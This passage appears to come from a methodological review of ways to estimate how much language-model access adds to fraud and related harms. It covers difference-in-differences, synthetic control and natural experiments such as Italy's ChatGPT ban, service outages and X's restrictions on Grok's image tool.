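*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the econometrics literature, warns that trends parallel in levels will generally not be parallel in logarithms, and vice versa. Parallel trends hold on every such scale only under strong conditions, such as random assignment to the groups. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) offers statistical tests for whether the choice of scale matters. In the example, the choice matters because the groups start at different levels. Unless both counts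 would have stayed flat, at most one of the two assumptions can be right.

Equal percentage changes are usually the better assumption for crime records. Many causes of fraud, such as growth in online shopping, should raise a large count by more than a small one. A change in the reporting rate also multiplies the count. Suppose people reported 10% more of the same scams, so that the count went from 100 to 110 in the more exposed group and from 200 to 220 in the less exposed group. The additive estimate would be that access prevented 10 scams, while the proportional estimate would correctly be zero. Some causes are additive, though. For example, a new gang might send the same number of messages in each language.

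### Testing the trends in earlier years

Data from before the release can help choose between the two estimates. Suppose that one year earlier there were 77 scams in the protected language and 160 in English. The counts then grew by similar percentages (30% and 25%) but by different numbers of scams (23 and 40), which favours the proportional estimate of 50. An event study extends this check by calculating a separate D for every period, relative to the last period before the release. The values before the release should be close to zero, and those after it show whether the effect appeared suddenly or built up.

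Groups that moved together in the past can still diverge later for reasons unrelated to the model. Ashesh Rambachan and Jonathan Roth proposed replacing exact parallel trends with a limit on how much the trends can differ. In one version, the gap between trends after the release can be at most some multiple of the largest gap before it. In the example, the protected language's growth factor was 1.039 times that of English in the earlier year. If the later gap was at most that large, in either direction, access added between 45 and 55 scams. If it was up to twice as large, access added between 40 and 60. The gap would have to be about 8.5 times as large as the earlier one to explain the whole estimate.

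These ranges leave out chance variation, which matters a great deal with counts this small. Even if scams occur independently, the 95% interval for the effect runs from about 3 to 84 scams. The earlier gap is also uncertain. The protected language's underlying growth factor that year could have been anywhere from 28% lower than that of English to 49% higher, so the check on earlier trends could easily miss a serious problem. The full method of Rambachan and Roth accounts for this uncertainty, and here it could not rule out an effect of zero. With a hundred times as many scams, the estimate would be 5,000 and the interval from chance alone would be narrower relative to it, at about 4,600 to 5,400. Real scams also come in campaigns, which makes the counts more variable than this calculation assumes.

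### A third difference for changes in reporting

A change in reporting cancels out only if it affects both groups. Suppose the police open a complaints website in the protected language in the same year that models learn to write it. Reports in that language will rise even if crime doesn't, and the rise will appear in D as an effect of access.

A negative control, meaning a crime that models should not affect, can reveal the problem. Suppose reports of bicycle theft rose 26% among speakers of the protected language, from 500 to 630, and 5% among English speakers, from 1,000 to 1,050. The website is the most likely reason for the gap, which suggests that reporting rose by a factor of 1.26/1.05, or 1.2, among speakers of the protected language relative to English speakers. Without models, we would then expect 100 × 1.3 × 1.2 = 156 recorded scams in the protected language, so the estimated effect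 falls from 50 to 24.

Like any correction based on a negative control, this triple difference fails if reporting of fraud and bicycle theft changed in different proportions, as it might after a television campaign about AI fraud. It also assumes that actual bicycle theft changed in the same way in both groups. Each added comparison also adds chance variation, which makes the estimate less precise.

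### When groups get access at different times

Companies often launch a product in some countries before others. The usual way to analyse such data is a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y = constant for the group + constant for the period + β × access + error

Access is 1 once a group has the model and 0 before. With two groups and two periods, β equals D. When groups get access at different times, β can be badly wrong. In this invented example, access adds 10 scams in a country's first year with a model and 40 in its second, and nothing else changes.

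| Year | Country with early access | Country with late access |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 (first year of access) | 100 |
| 3 | 140 | 110 (first year of access) |

Between years 1 and 2, scams rose by 10 more in the early country than in the late one, which is a fair estimate of the effect of access. Between years 2 and 3, they rose by 10 in the late country and by 30 in the early one. The regression uses the early country as the comparison for this period, although it already has access, and gets −20. Averaging 10 and −20 gives a β of −5. This estimate is negative even though access increased scams in both countries, because the regression gives the early country's second-year effect of 40 a weight of −1/2 when it combines the three effects.

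Negative weights bias the estimate most when effects change over time. The effects of language model access probably change in this way, because offenders learn to use the models and the models improve.

Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna devised a remedy that never uses a group with access as a comparison. For groups that first get access in period g, the effect in a later period t is

effect(g, t) = change from g − 1 to t in those groups − change from g − 1 to t in groups still without access at t

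An analyst then averages these effects with weights that can't be negative. The method removes a bias, but it still requires a comparison group without access. In the example, it correctly gives 10 for the early country in year 2 but gives no estimate for year 3, because both countries have access by then. If a third country had no access and stayed at 100, the method would recover all three effects (10, 40 and 10) and their true average of 20.

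Two recent papers tested how much published results change when the older regression is replaced with a method like Callaway and Sant'Anna's. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, re-estimated 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The sign reversed in 14.9% of comparisons, but the two estimates also differed significantly in only 3.9%. The newer method was less precise, with standard errors 40% larger on average. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, applied the same protocol to 40 papers in business journals and found more disagreement, with sign reversals in 25.1% of comparisons and significant ones in 10.2%. The disagreement was concentrated in a few papers, in data where units enter and leave, and in designs where every unit eventually gets the treatment. Language model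 data would probably have the last two features, so the business results seem more relevant.

Synthetic control is useful when only one country or language is heavily exposed and no single comparison has moved with it. An algorithm gives the comparison series nonnegative weights that add up to 1, chosen so that their weighted average matches the exposed series before the release. Suppose scams in one language numbered 100, 110 and 120 in the three years before a release. Language A had 80, 100 and 90, and language B had 120, 120 and 150. Neither language matches well alone, but with a weight of 0.5 each, they average 100, 110 and 120. If A and B then rise to 100 and 160, the synthetic count is 130, and the estimated effect is the actual count minus 130. With only three earlier years, such a match could easily be a coincidence. The method also needs comparison languages that the model doesn't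 affect.

### Who is less exposed?

Language models are available in most of the world, so a group without access is hard to find. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2023) instead used less exposed groups to estimate ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They compared it with its Russian-language version and a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI does not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China, and with two mathematics forums, because ChatGPT was bad at mathematics at the time. Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% relative to the four other sites, and the gap grew to about 25% within six months.

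People in Russia and China could still reach ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. If that reduced posting on the comparison sites too, the true effect on Stack Overflow was larger than 16%. The mathematics forums would make a poor comparison today because models are now very good at mathematics. Any group that an analyst chooses because models are bad at helping it is likely to stop being a valid comparison after a few years.

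Comparing countries works less well for crime than for programming questions, because victims and offenders are often in different countries. If a provider blocks a country, its residents lose access, but a scam compound abroad that targets them does not. The analyst would have to group crimes by the offender's location, which victims seldom know. A short ban on one service, like Italy's in 2023, has the same problem.

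Languages are more promising because victims can usually report which language the scammer used. NCSC New Zealand's *The use of AI to target regional, culturally significant language groups* notes that scams in te reo Māori and Pacific Island languages have been a small minority of reported incidents, partly because translation tools were poor and human translators were expensive. In The Record's *Japan orgs targeted by CoGUI phishing kit impersonating Amazon, Rakuten*, an executive at the security company Proofpoint said that phishing in Japanese had been rare for many years for similar reasons, and that language models had removed the barrier.

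Comparing scam emails in Japanese with those in English would attribute one phishing kit's whole output to language models. *Over 80 per cent of scam emails globally targeted Japan in May* (The Star, 2025) reports that Proofpoint analysed 240 million scam emails from May 2025 and found that 81.4% targeted Japanese speakers. Most of the emails aimed at Japan used a single Chinese-language crime program, and their number plunged during the Lunar New Year. The program was probably CoGUI, a kit for making and sending phishing messages, which The Record reports was in use by October 2024 and sent 172 million messages in January 2025 alone. Worldwide, monthly scam emails stayed between 100 and 200 million before 2025 and then passed 500 million, two years after ChatGPT's release but only months after CoGUI appeared.

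The kit's users may have used a model to write their Japanese, in which case access is partly responsible. But they need to translate a fake Amazon notice only once, and anyone sending millions of copies could afford a human translator. A model probably makes more difference to messages tailored to one recipient. The Proofpoint executive's own example was a supplier asking a Japanese school district to change its payment details. A comparison limited to such messages would be more convincing than one based on total volume, though it would have far fewer cases.

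Scams in languages that models still write badly could serve as the less exposed group. Gibson (2026), in *What scammers still can't fake in isiZulu*, cites tests in 64 African languages, and models did much worse in most of them than in English. The analyst would have to sort scams by the language of the message, not the victim's language, because South Africa's isiZulu speakers also bank in English and receive scams in it. Local criminals also complicate the comparison. In an INTERPOL survey, 72% of 36 African countries reported organised scam centres, and a centre in Durban can hire native isiZulu speakers. The number of scams in isiZulu then depends on local hiring, and there is no strong reason to expect it to follow the trend in English.

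Another option is to compare crimes that need a lot of text, such as romance scams, with crimes that need none, such as bicycle theft. The same police force records both, which reduces differences in reporting. But their causes have little in common, so the parallel trends assumption is harder to believe. Thieves may also switch to fraud once a model makes it easier. Bicycle theft would fall, and D would wrongly include that fall as additional fraud.

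Exposure can also be a matter of degree. Bian, Pagel and Tang (2023) studied an Apple policy that limited how apps could track iPhone users in *Consumer Surveillance and Financial Fraud*. They compared American zip codes with different shares of iPhone users and estimated that fraud complaints fall by about 3% if 10% more people disallow tracking. The design works because the policy protects victims, and an analyst can learn where victims live and which phones they use. With language models, the offenders' use matters most, and nobody has data on how it varies by place.

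### Spillovers and the missing total

A spillover is an effect of one group's access on the harm recorded in another. In the hypothetical language example, fraudsters who once wrote in English might use a model to move into the protected language, where victims are less wary. There would then be fewer English scams than without models, and mL would be negative. If models instead helped fraudsters in both languages, mL would be positive.

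The table shows four possibilities, assuming equal percentage growth without models. All of them fit the observed counts of 180 and 260.

| English scams without access | Added in English | Added in the protected language | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | −20 | 40 | 20 |
| 260 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 240 | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| 200 | 60 | 80 | 140 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 50 in every row. On the proportional scale, we can conclude only that the factor by which access multiplied scams in the protected language was 1.38 times the factor for English. If access had doubled scams in both languages, the estimate would be zero. A study without an unexposed group can therefore estimate the relative effect precisely without determining the total marginal contribution. A larger sample doesn't help, because the effect on the comparison group would still be unknown.

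Outside information about that group can narrow the range. Suppose a reliable detector showed that models wrote at most 10% of the English scams. If access adds scams only through messages that models write, it added at most 26 in English. Without access, there would have been at least 234 English scams, so the total added in both languages is at most 89. If no fraudsters moved from one language to the other, the total is also at least 50. The best comparison group is therefore one in which few offenders use models, even if another group is more similar in other ways.

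### Lessons from broadband, Craigslist and online petitions

Earlier technologies reached some places before others, which gave researchers better comparison groups than language models do. Between 2014 and 2016, the Chinese government chose 117 cities in three batches to receive faster broadband under its Broadband China programme. Economists compared 108 of the pilot cities with 173 others from 2006 to 2020, counting criminal convictions and other first-instance judgments for financial fraud that courts had posted online. They estimate that the programme added about 16 cases a year per pilot city, or 26% of the pilot cities' average at the start, and raised cases per resident by 24%. The effect was largest in the first year and then faded.

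The choice between additive and proportional trends could matter a lot. Over the whole period, pilot cities averaged 25 cases a year and the others 9.5. If fraud had doubled everywhere for reasons unrelated to broadband, cities with these averages would have gained 25 and 9.5 cases, and D would have been 15.5 even though broadband had no effect. The economists found no significant gap between the groups' trends in the four years before the pilots, which counts against this explanation. But fraud cases rose steeply in both groups after 2014, so small differences in earlier years may not predict later ones. Two estimators designed for staggered dates also gave positive effects, one of them nearly 23 cases, but they address negative weights and would not correct an unsuitable scale.

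The economists considered reporting more carefully than most researchers who study crime and technology. Chinese officials' promotion can depend on keeping recorded crime low, so the economists controlled for changes of mayor or party secretary, when they expected officials to be most tempted to under-report. Broadband also makes it easier for victims to report fraud. To test whether this explained the effect, the economists left out the ten cities with the highest internet use and those that opened the first internet courts, and the effect remained. This test can't rule out a change in reporting, because broadband could have raised reporting in all the other pilot cities too. A comparison with crimes unrelated to the internet would have been a better check.

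They came close to one when they split fraud by how much it depends on technology. Credit card, loan and fundraising fraud rose more than insurance and securities fraud, as one would expect if broadband were the cause. But the less technical types also rose significantly. Either broadband contributed to those too, or something else was raising recorded fraud in the pilot cities.

Antonoudi, Seay and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of the online marketplace on fraud*, found an effect in the opposite direction for Craigslist, a classified advertising website that opened in San Francisco in 1995 and spread to other American cities over the next decade. They compared about 380 metropolitan areas and estimated that Craigslist's arrival reduced fraud arrests by 11% to 23% when larger areas count for more, and by 7% to 10% when all areas count equally.

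The evidence for a fall is weaker than the summary suggests. Antonoudi and colleagues report no significant differences between areas before Craigslist arrived, but their results include two. With all areas counted equally, places that later got Craigslist had about 0.8 fewer arrests per 10,000 people, relative to the others, five years before it arrived and about 0.7 fewer four years before. The estimated effect of Craigslist in the same sample is also 0.7. The weighted results have no significant early gaps, but going by the printed standard errors, the 23% estimate is significant at the usual threshold and the 11% estimate narrowly misses it.

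Even if we were certain that arrests fell, that would not show that fraud fell, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose Craigslist increased fraud by 20%, but police made 30% fewer arrests per fraud because victims now knew offenders only by an email address. Arrests would fall by 16% (1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84). Language models could have the same effect on arrest data, since they help offenders work from abroad and in languages other than their own. Arrests are therefore a poor outcome measure for a study of language models, however good the comparison group is.

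The third case directly involves a language model, but no crime. Change.org, a petition website, added a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. It launched the tool fully in the United States, Britain and Canada in October 2023, but not in Australia until late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues used the eleven weeks between the two launches as a natural experiment in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2026). They compared those weeks with 65 weeks before the company began testing the tool, and left out the 26 weeks of testing because they didn't know which users had access.

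The tool made the median petition 54 words (49%) longer, with a more varied vocabulary and more complicated sentences. It also made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive. But the share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 6.4 to a rise of 1.3. The tool may have had no effect on petitions' success or may have reduced it, but it is unlikely to have improved it much.

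This result matters for fraud research because it shows that better-written text does not necessarily persuade more people, so better-written phishing emails may not mean more victims. But the comparison between petitions and phishing is limited. Petitions depend on their writers to share them with friends, and Corpus and colleagues suspect that people put less effort into promoting text they didn't write. A fraudster who messages a million strangers does not depend on that effort.

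The comparison also depends heavily on Australia, which held a national referendum on 14 October 2023. The referendum may have drawn unusual attention to petitions there and made the other countries look worse. The researchers checked their results with a synthetic control that added New Zealand and India, neither of which had parallel trends by itself, and got similar results. For the number of people writing petitions, even Australia had not followed the same trend as the other countries, so they replaced difference-in-differences with a forecast from earlier data, which showed no clear change. A study of fraud could face the same problem, since the number of offenders may not follow parallel trends even where the style of their messages does.

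By the time Change.org fully launched its tool, people in all four countries could already use ChatGPT. The estimate is therefore the effect of adding one convenient tool when similar ones are already available. General-purpose models could have changed petitions in Australia as much as in the other three countries without affecting this estimate. If a provider of language models delayed a new feature in some countries, researchers could use the same design to learn how much that feature adds to fraud, but not how much fraud depends on language models as a whole.

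## Bans, outages and restrictions as natural experiments

A natural experiment is a change in access that happens for reasons unrelated to the outcome under study, like Change.org's later launch in Australia. Bans, outages and restrictions also change access. Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks, providers' servers fail every few days, and the social network X restricted its chatbot's image tool. Researchers have used events like these to study programming, share trading and education. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used one to estimate an effect on fraud or computer intrusions.

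### From a change in access to an effect of use

A ban can reveal a model's effect on crime only if its timing is unrelated to the amount of crime. If a government bans a model because fraud has surged, fraud may well fall afterwards, since surges tend to end anyway. The ban must also reduce use, and researchers must be able to find the crimes of the people who lost access. If all of that holds, and the ban affects crime only by reducing use, then

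effect of use = change in harm / change in use

The changes in harm and in language model use are both measured against what would have happened without the ban. Suppose 400 of a country's 1,000 fraudsters use a language model, and a ban makes 200 of them stop and reduces monthly frauds from 500 to 480. The effect of use is 20/200, or 0.1 frauds a month per user.

Econometricians call the ban an instrumental variable. The estimate of 0.1 extra frauds a month per user holds only for the 200 fraudsters who stopped using a model because of the ban, and it assumes that the ban didn't lead anyone to start using one. The 200 who got around the ban may be more committed criminals who benefit more from a model. If access adds 0.5 frauds a month for each of them, it adds 120 a month across all 400 users. Multiplying 0.1 by 400 would give only 40.

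The formula is sensitive to mistakes about use. If 100 of the 200 who stopped had switched to another model, the number of people using any model fell by only 100, and the effect is 0.2. A small change in use also magnifies other errors. If five fewer victims report a fraud for an unrelated reason, the estimate is off by 0.025 when 200 fraudsters stop using the model and by 0.25 when only 20 do.

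Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, applied this approach to 113 students in two programming courses at a Dutch university, using ChatGPT outages as the change in access. They couldn't see who used ChatGPT, so they had it answer each homework question 50 times and measured how closely a student's code resembled the nearest answer. They found that use reduced learning in the long run. Their measure detects copied code but not requests for an explanation. An outage prevents both, so the estimated effect of copying can include the effect of losing explanations. A fraud study that measured use by counting model-written emails would have the same problem, because an outage also stops fraudsters from using the model to translate scripts and research targets.

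### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI blocked the service for internet addresses in Italy. OpenAI restored it on 28 April after adding an age check and letting people object to the use of their data for training. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) note in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the authority gave no warning and acted for privacy rather than economic reasons. Crime doesn't seem to have influenced the decision either, so the timing is about as good as researchers can expect in an observational study.

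Most of the evidence concerns programmers, because the code-sharing website GitHub records the time of everything they do in public projects. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first analysis of the ban, from April 2023, found that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% for two working days and then recovered, while more people used tools to get around the block. Their 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced that analysis. It compares more than 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the ban and four after it, and finds no systematic effect on experienced developers' output, apart from a small drop in routine tasks such as resolving reported problems.

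Less experienced developers, those with accounts created in 2017 or later, seemed to do better without ChatGPT. The share who produced something on a given day rose about 2 percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. After Kreitmeir and Raschky adjusted for testing many outcomes, the rise in accepted changes remained statistically significant, but the rise in output on their main measure did not.

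Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and estimated that the ban reduced Italian developers' output by 6.4% (95% interval about 2% to 10%). Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users, with no significant change in more experienced groups. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that four days were too short for Kreitmeir and Raschky to see the full effect, but their weekly estimates show the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, which includes those four days. The disagreement more likely comes from how the two teams measured output and chose their comparison groups. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted every action.

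Another result raises doubts about the comparison with France and Portugal. In the four weeks after the ban, Italian developers reviewed and discussed one another's code 9.6% more than before the ban, relative to developers in the other countries. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the increase to the return of ChatGPT. However, Italians had ChatGPT both before and after the ban, and these activities didn't fall significantly during it. It seems at least as likely that something else had changed in one of the countries by May.

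Neither team knows how much Italian developers' use of ChatGPT fell. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian searches for VPNs jumped on the first working day after the ban and returned to normal over the next three. About 9% more people used hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, that week. To test whether circumvention had distorted their results, Bonabi and colleagues looked at the first week alone, when they expected few people to have a VPN, but the search data make that assumption doubtful.

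If 40% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and half of them lost access, use fell by 20 percentage points. Under the scaling formula, a 6.4% fall in total output then means a 32% fall for each developer who lost access. Those developers would need a 47% increase to return to their earlier output, well above the 26% increase in completed tasks that a field experiment cited by Bonabi and colleagues found for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. ChatGPT and Copilot are different products, but the gap suggests that more developers lost access than in this example or that part of the 6.4% fall has another cause.

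The studies also differ on which alternatives to ChatGPT were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Italians could still use Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard. Copilot was available throughout, so Bonabi and colleagues tested whether developers switched to it by comparing projects in programming languages it fully supported with projects in languages it didn't. Output fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Bonabi and colleagues consider these declines similar, and the difference is within the margin of error, but a smaller decline in the first group is also what one would expect if some developers switched to Copilot.

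A ban can affect an outcome, such as share prices, without changing anyone's use. Bertomeu and colleagues estimated that during Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian companies whose work could benefit most from ChatGPT lost about 9% of their value relative to less exposed companies, while the Italian market as a whole didn't change significantly. The exposed companies' shares did not recover notably in the two months after ChatGPT returned. Investors may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter AI regulation. If so, dividing the 9% by the fall in use would not give a meaningful estimate of the effect of use.

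### Why the ban reveals little about crime

The Italian ban has the same problem as other comparisons between countries, because the people who defraud Italians are often abroad, where the ban did not apply. The ban may also have cut off fraudsters in Italy who target Germans, but that effect would not appear in Italian crime records, which cover victims in Italy.

Bertomeu and colleagues solved a similar problem for financial analysts. They used office telephone numbers to locate analysts, then compared those in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban. The equivalent for fraud would be to compare offenders in Italy with offenders abroad who target the same victims, but fraudsters don't disclose where they work. The internet address behind an attack doesn't help much, since it often belongs to a hacked computer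 in a third country.

April 2023 was also early in ChatGPT's adoption. If few offenders were using it by then, even a large effect of losing access on each user would have changed total crime too little to detect in national records.

Random variation would be a problem even if every offender lived in Italy. Suppose model access increases fraud by 10%, from 100 cases to 110. If a ban halves use and the added harm falls in proportion, the count drops by about 5%, to 105. Suppose also that the monthly count typically varies by 15% at random. A month-long ban would then have only about a 6% chance of producing a statistically significant result, and about one in six of those results would wrongly show that the ban increased fraud.

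A standard formula gives the length of ban that would have an 80% chance of revealing the effect at the usual 5% significance level:

months needed = (2.8 × monthly noise / expected fall)²

It optimistically assumes that each month's noise is independent of the next month's and that we know exactly what the average count would have been without a ban. A comparison country reduces the noise if its monthly counts rise and fall with Italy's. If the correlation is 0.9, the noise in the difference between the two countries is 6.7%.

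| Situation (invented) | Expected fall | Monthly noise | Months of ban needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offenders are in Italy | 5% | 15% | 71 |
| The same, with a good comparison country | 5% | 6.7% | 14 |
| A fifth of offenders are in Italy | 1% | 15% | 1,764 |
| The same, with a good comparison country | 1% | 6.7% | 353 |

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted four weeks, so a study that found no change in Italian fraud in April 2023 would be almost no evidence that language models don't contribute to fraud. If it found a large change, we should suspect a coincidence.

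### Outages and the matched-window design

Outages are much shorter than bans, but they happen often enough for researchers to average over many of them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages during American trading hours in 2023. According to Chong, in *Generative AI and the stock market*, the outages lasted between 18 minutes and four hours, and trading fell markedly only after about half an hour, so investors were probably using ChatGPT to analyse information before trading rather than to place trades. Chong puts the fall at roughly 10% of average volume, while another article from SMU, the Singapore university where the research took place, puts it at 6%.

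A larger study, *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026), uses 21 outages from 2023 and 2024. Its matched-window design compares trading in each share during each five-minute interval of an outage with trading in the same interval on the previous five trading days. Trading is heavier at some times of day than others, so matching by time keeps the daily pattern from being mistaken for an effect of the outage. During outages, the volume of trades by private investors was 5.6% lower and the number of trades was 6.3% lower.

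The 5.6% estimate has a 95% interval from about 1% to 10%, which is wide for a study with 1.56 million observations. One unusual afternoon can affect thousands of shares at once, so precision depends largely on the number of outages. As He acknowledges, some investors may also have switched to other chatbots, in which case the estimate understates the effect of AI tools in general.

Neither study observes whether investors stopped using ChatGPT, but there is indirect evidence that they did. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes research that compared investors' trades with the sentiment an AI model found in company information. Private investors' trades began to follow that sentiment almost immediately after ChatGPT's release and stopped following it during outages. This shows that use fell, but not by how much.

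Outages don't always occur at random times. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026) covers 5,868 incidents at 30 AI and internet companies between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the disruptions at model developers that had a stated cause, 19% came from too much demand and 27% from a failure at a cloud company the developer relied on. Demand may be high because of some event that also affects crime, and a cloud failure can take down banks and shops as well as the model. A software bug at the model developer is a much better natural experiment, but 95% of the developers' status reports give no cause.

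Normal periods are also hard to find because outages are so frequent. Disruptions lasting one to 24 hours at one or more of the 17 model developers covered about 14% of all hours, so a period that looks normal for one model may fall within another's outage. During an outage, offenders can usually find another model that works.

### Which harms change within hours?

Wu also used the outages to study automated trading on Ethereum, a public blockchain. This seems to be the closest that published research has come to studying harm. Some traders carry out "sandwich attacks", in which a program detects another person's pending purchase, buys first to push up the price that person pays, and sells immediately afterwards. The blockchain records both these trades and the release of new trading programs, so researchers can see which of the two depends on AI.

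On the day of an eight-hour outage at OpenAI or Anthropic, the number of traders who released a new program fell to 67% of its usual level, with a 95% interval from 49% to 92%. It was 82% the next day and 66% the day after. It rose to 123% on the fourth day, although that increase could be chance. Over the four days, releases were about 15% lower than usual. Sandwich attacks and other trades by existing programs showed no detectable decline. Wu concludes that traders use AI to write their programs, which then run without it.

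Much the same could be true of cybercrime. If a criminal used a model last month to write malware, an outage today doesn't stop the malware. A researcher who looked only at today's attacks would wrongly conclude that models make no difference. The study is otherwise only a rough guide to crime. Most of the programs were unrelated to sandwich attacks, and on Base, a second blockchain that Wu examined, only 50 of 29,120 were related to them. The number of traders making sandwich attacks on Ethereum also fell by more than a third between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, while AI tools were improving. The attacks require seeing other people's orders early, which a model can't make possible.

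An outage can reveal an effect only if offenders need the model at the moment they act and the records show when they acted.

| Harm | Would an outage have an effect within hours? | Time in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Replies in a romance scam | Probably, if workers rely on a model to translate | The chat platform has the exact time |
| Money lost to a romance scam | Unlikely, since victims pay after weeks of conversation | Banks have the exact time of payment |
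| New phishing messages | Possibly, if a model writes each one separately | Email filters have the exact time |
| Break-ins by AI-driven attack programs | Probably, if the program relies on a hosted model | Often unknown until an investigation |
| Ransomware complaints | No, since the attack may have begun weeks earlier | The date of the complaint |

The third row seems the most practical. A security company could compare the number of malicious emails it catches during outages with the number at the same hour on other days. If the matched difference typically varies by 30%, the company would need 283 outages to detect a 5% fall, using the formula for the length of a ban. It would need four times as many to detect a 2.5% fall. Wu's registry has 709 disruptions of suitable length at model developers, though most affect only one developer.

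Researchers would also have to keep counting after the service returned. If a spammer sends 1,000 fewer emails during an outage and 800 more that evening, the outage prevented only 200. The rise in program releases on the fourth day of Wu's study may be a similar rebound. Even the net figure would not measure the effect of losing access permanently. An offender who permanently loses a model has time to find a substitute, so the effect per day could be smaller than in an outage. It could also be larger, because a two-hour outage leaves offenders with everything they have already made or learned. Wu cites research in which customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down.

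Harms that come in bursts can also produce false results. Wu counted forced sales of borrowers' collateral, which happen when prices fall, and found that they were about a quarter as frequent during outages as on nearby days. The interval around that estimate, 11% to 61%, excludes 100%, which would mean no change. But in one comparison that kept the set of outages constant, forced sales were already low before the outages began, and the drop did not start and end with them. Wu doesn't explain the result but suggests that it may reflect when prices happened to fall. Large phishing campaigns are just as irregular, so an apparent effect on phishing deserves the same caution if it doesn't start and stop with the outage.

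### Grok's image restrictions

Researchers can sometimes count misuse directly, without relying on victims to report it. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Users on X could ask Grok to alter photographs of other people, and it posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December 2025, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The methods for measuring a restriction are the same for images as for text.

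The 14-fold increase followed a burst of publicity, not a change in access. Users could already make such images, and AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) notes that requests to undress people had been growing throughout December. Interest then rose sharply after Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. None of these images would have existed without Grok, but access alone doesn't explain why so many people made them that week. An analyst who mistook 31 December for the tool's release date would attribute the effect of publicity to access.

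X limited image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January, and about a week later announced that Grok would no longer put real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics found that 53% of the images in its sample from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire, and that the share fell below 10% by 13–14 January. It interpreted the drop as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards by then.

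The limit to paying users could also explain the fall. These users made 22% of the images before the limit and nearly all afterwards. Suppose minimal attire had always appeared in 10% of paying users' images and 65% of everyone else's. The overall share before the limit would have been 0.22 × 10% + 0.78 × 65%, or 53%. Excluding everyone else would then reduce it to 10%, even if no paying user changed their requests and X added no other safeguard. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often minimal attire appeared in paying users' images before the limit.

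The share also doesn't measure the number of images, which Conger and colleagues say fell significantly after the limit. If the number halved while the share fell from 50% to 10%, images of people in minimal attire would have fallen by 90%. But X acted because of the surge, so the timing depended on the harm, unlike in Italy. Interest in a fad usually fades within weeks, and simply comparing early January with late January would attribute all of that decline to the restrictions.

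Displacement to other tools is harder to see. The restrictions on X didn't extend to Grok's own app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. AI Forensics found that on 20 January Grok could still sexualise images of real people. Other image and video generators can do the same. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of such images on the forum 4chan, describes users who request pictures of a particular person and others who make them. Someone who lost access to Grok could therefore get an image without learning to use another tool.

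If the restrictions removed a million sexualised images from X and people made 400,000 elsewhere instead, a count of posts on X would overstate the total reduction by two-thirds. Each displaced image might do less harm, or a different kind of harm. On X, 95% of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to other people's posts, so the person in the picture and their followers were likely to see the image. An image that stays on someone's computer may never reach the victim. A good study would count images on several sites and weight them by how many people saw them.

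Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok altogether on 12 January. Comparing them with neighbouring countries would avoid some of these problems, but their governments were also reacting to the surge. And as with Italian fraud, people abroad could still make images of Malaysians.

### Open-weight models and leaked tools

The release of an open-weight model is a one-time natural experiment. Nobody can withdraw access later, so researchers can't check whether harm would fall again without it. Access also often spreads gradually, because running a large model takes suitable hardware and some skill. Researchers can then only compare counts of harm before and after the release, and this comparison has all the problems it had for ChatGPT.

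Open-weight models also make bans and outages less informative. If four-fifths of the offenders who lose a hosted model switch to a downloaded one, model use falls by only a fifth as much as it would if none switched. Assuming the downloaded model is just as useful to them, the expected drop in harm is also a fifth as large, and detecting it takes 25 times as many months or outages. Italians had few alternatives to ChatGPT in April 2023, but offenders who lost one provider to a ban today would have many, so the ban would measure only the harm that provider adds beyond what the alternatives enable.

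Withdrawing a downloadable tool has much the same problem. After GitHub removed the attack program ARTEX, people who already had copies could keep using and sharing them, and the removal may even have drawn attention to the program.

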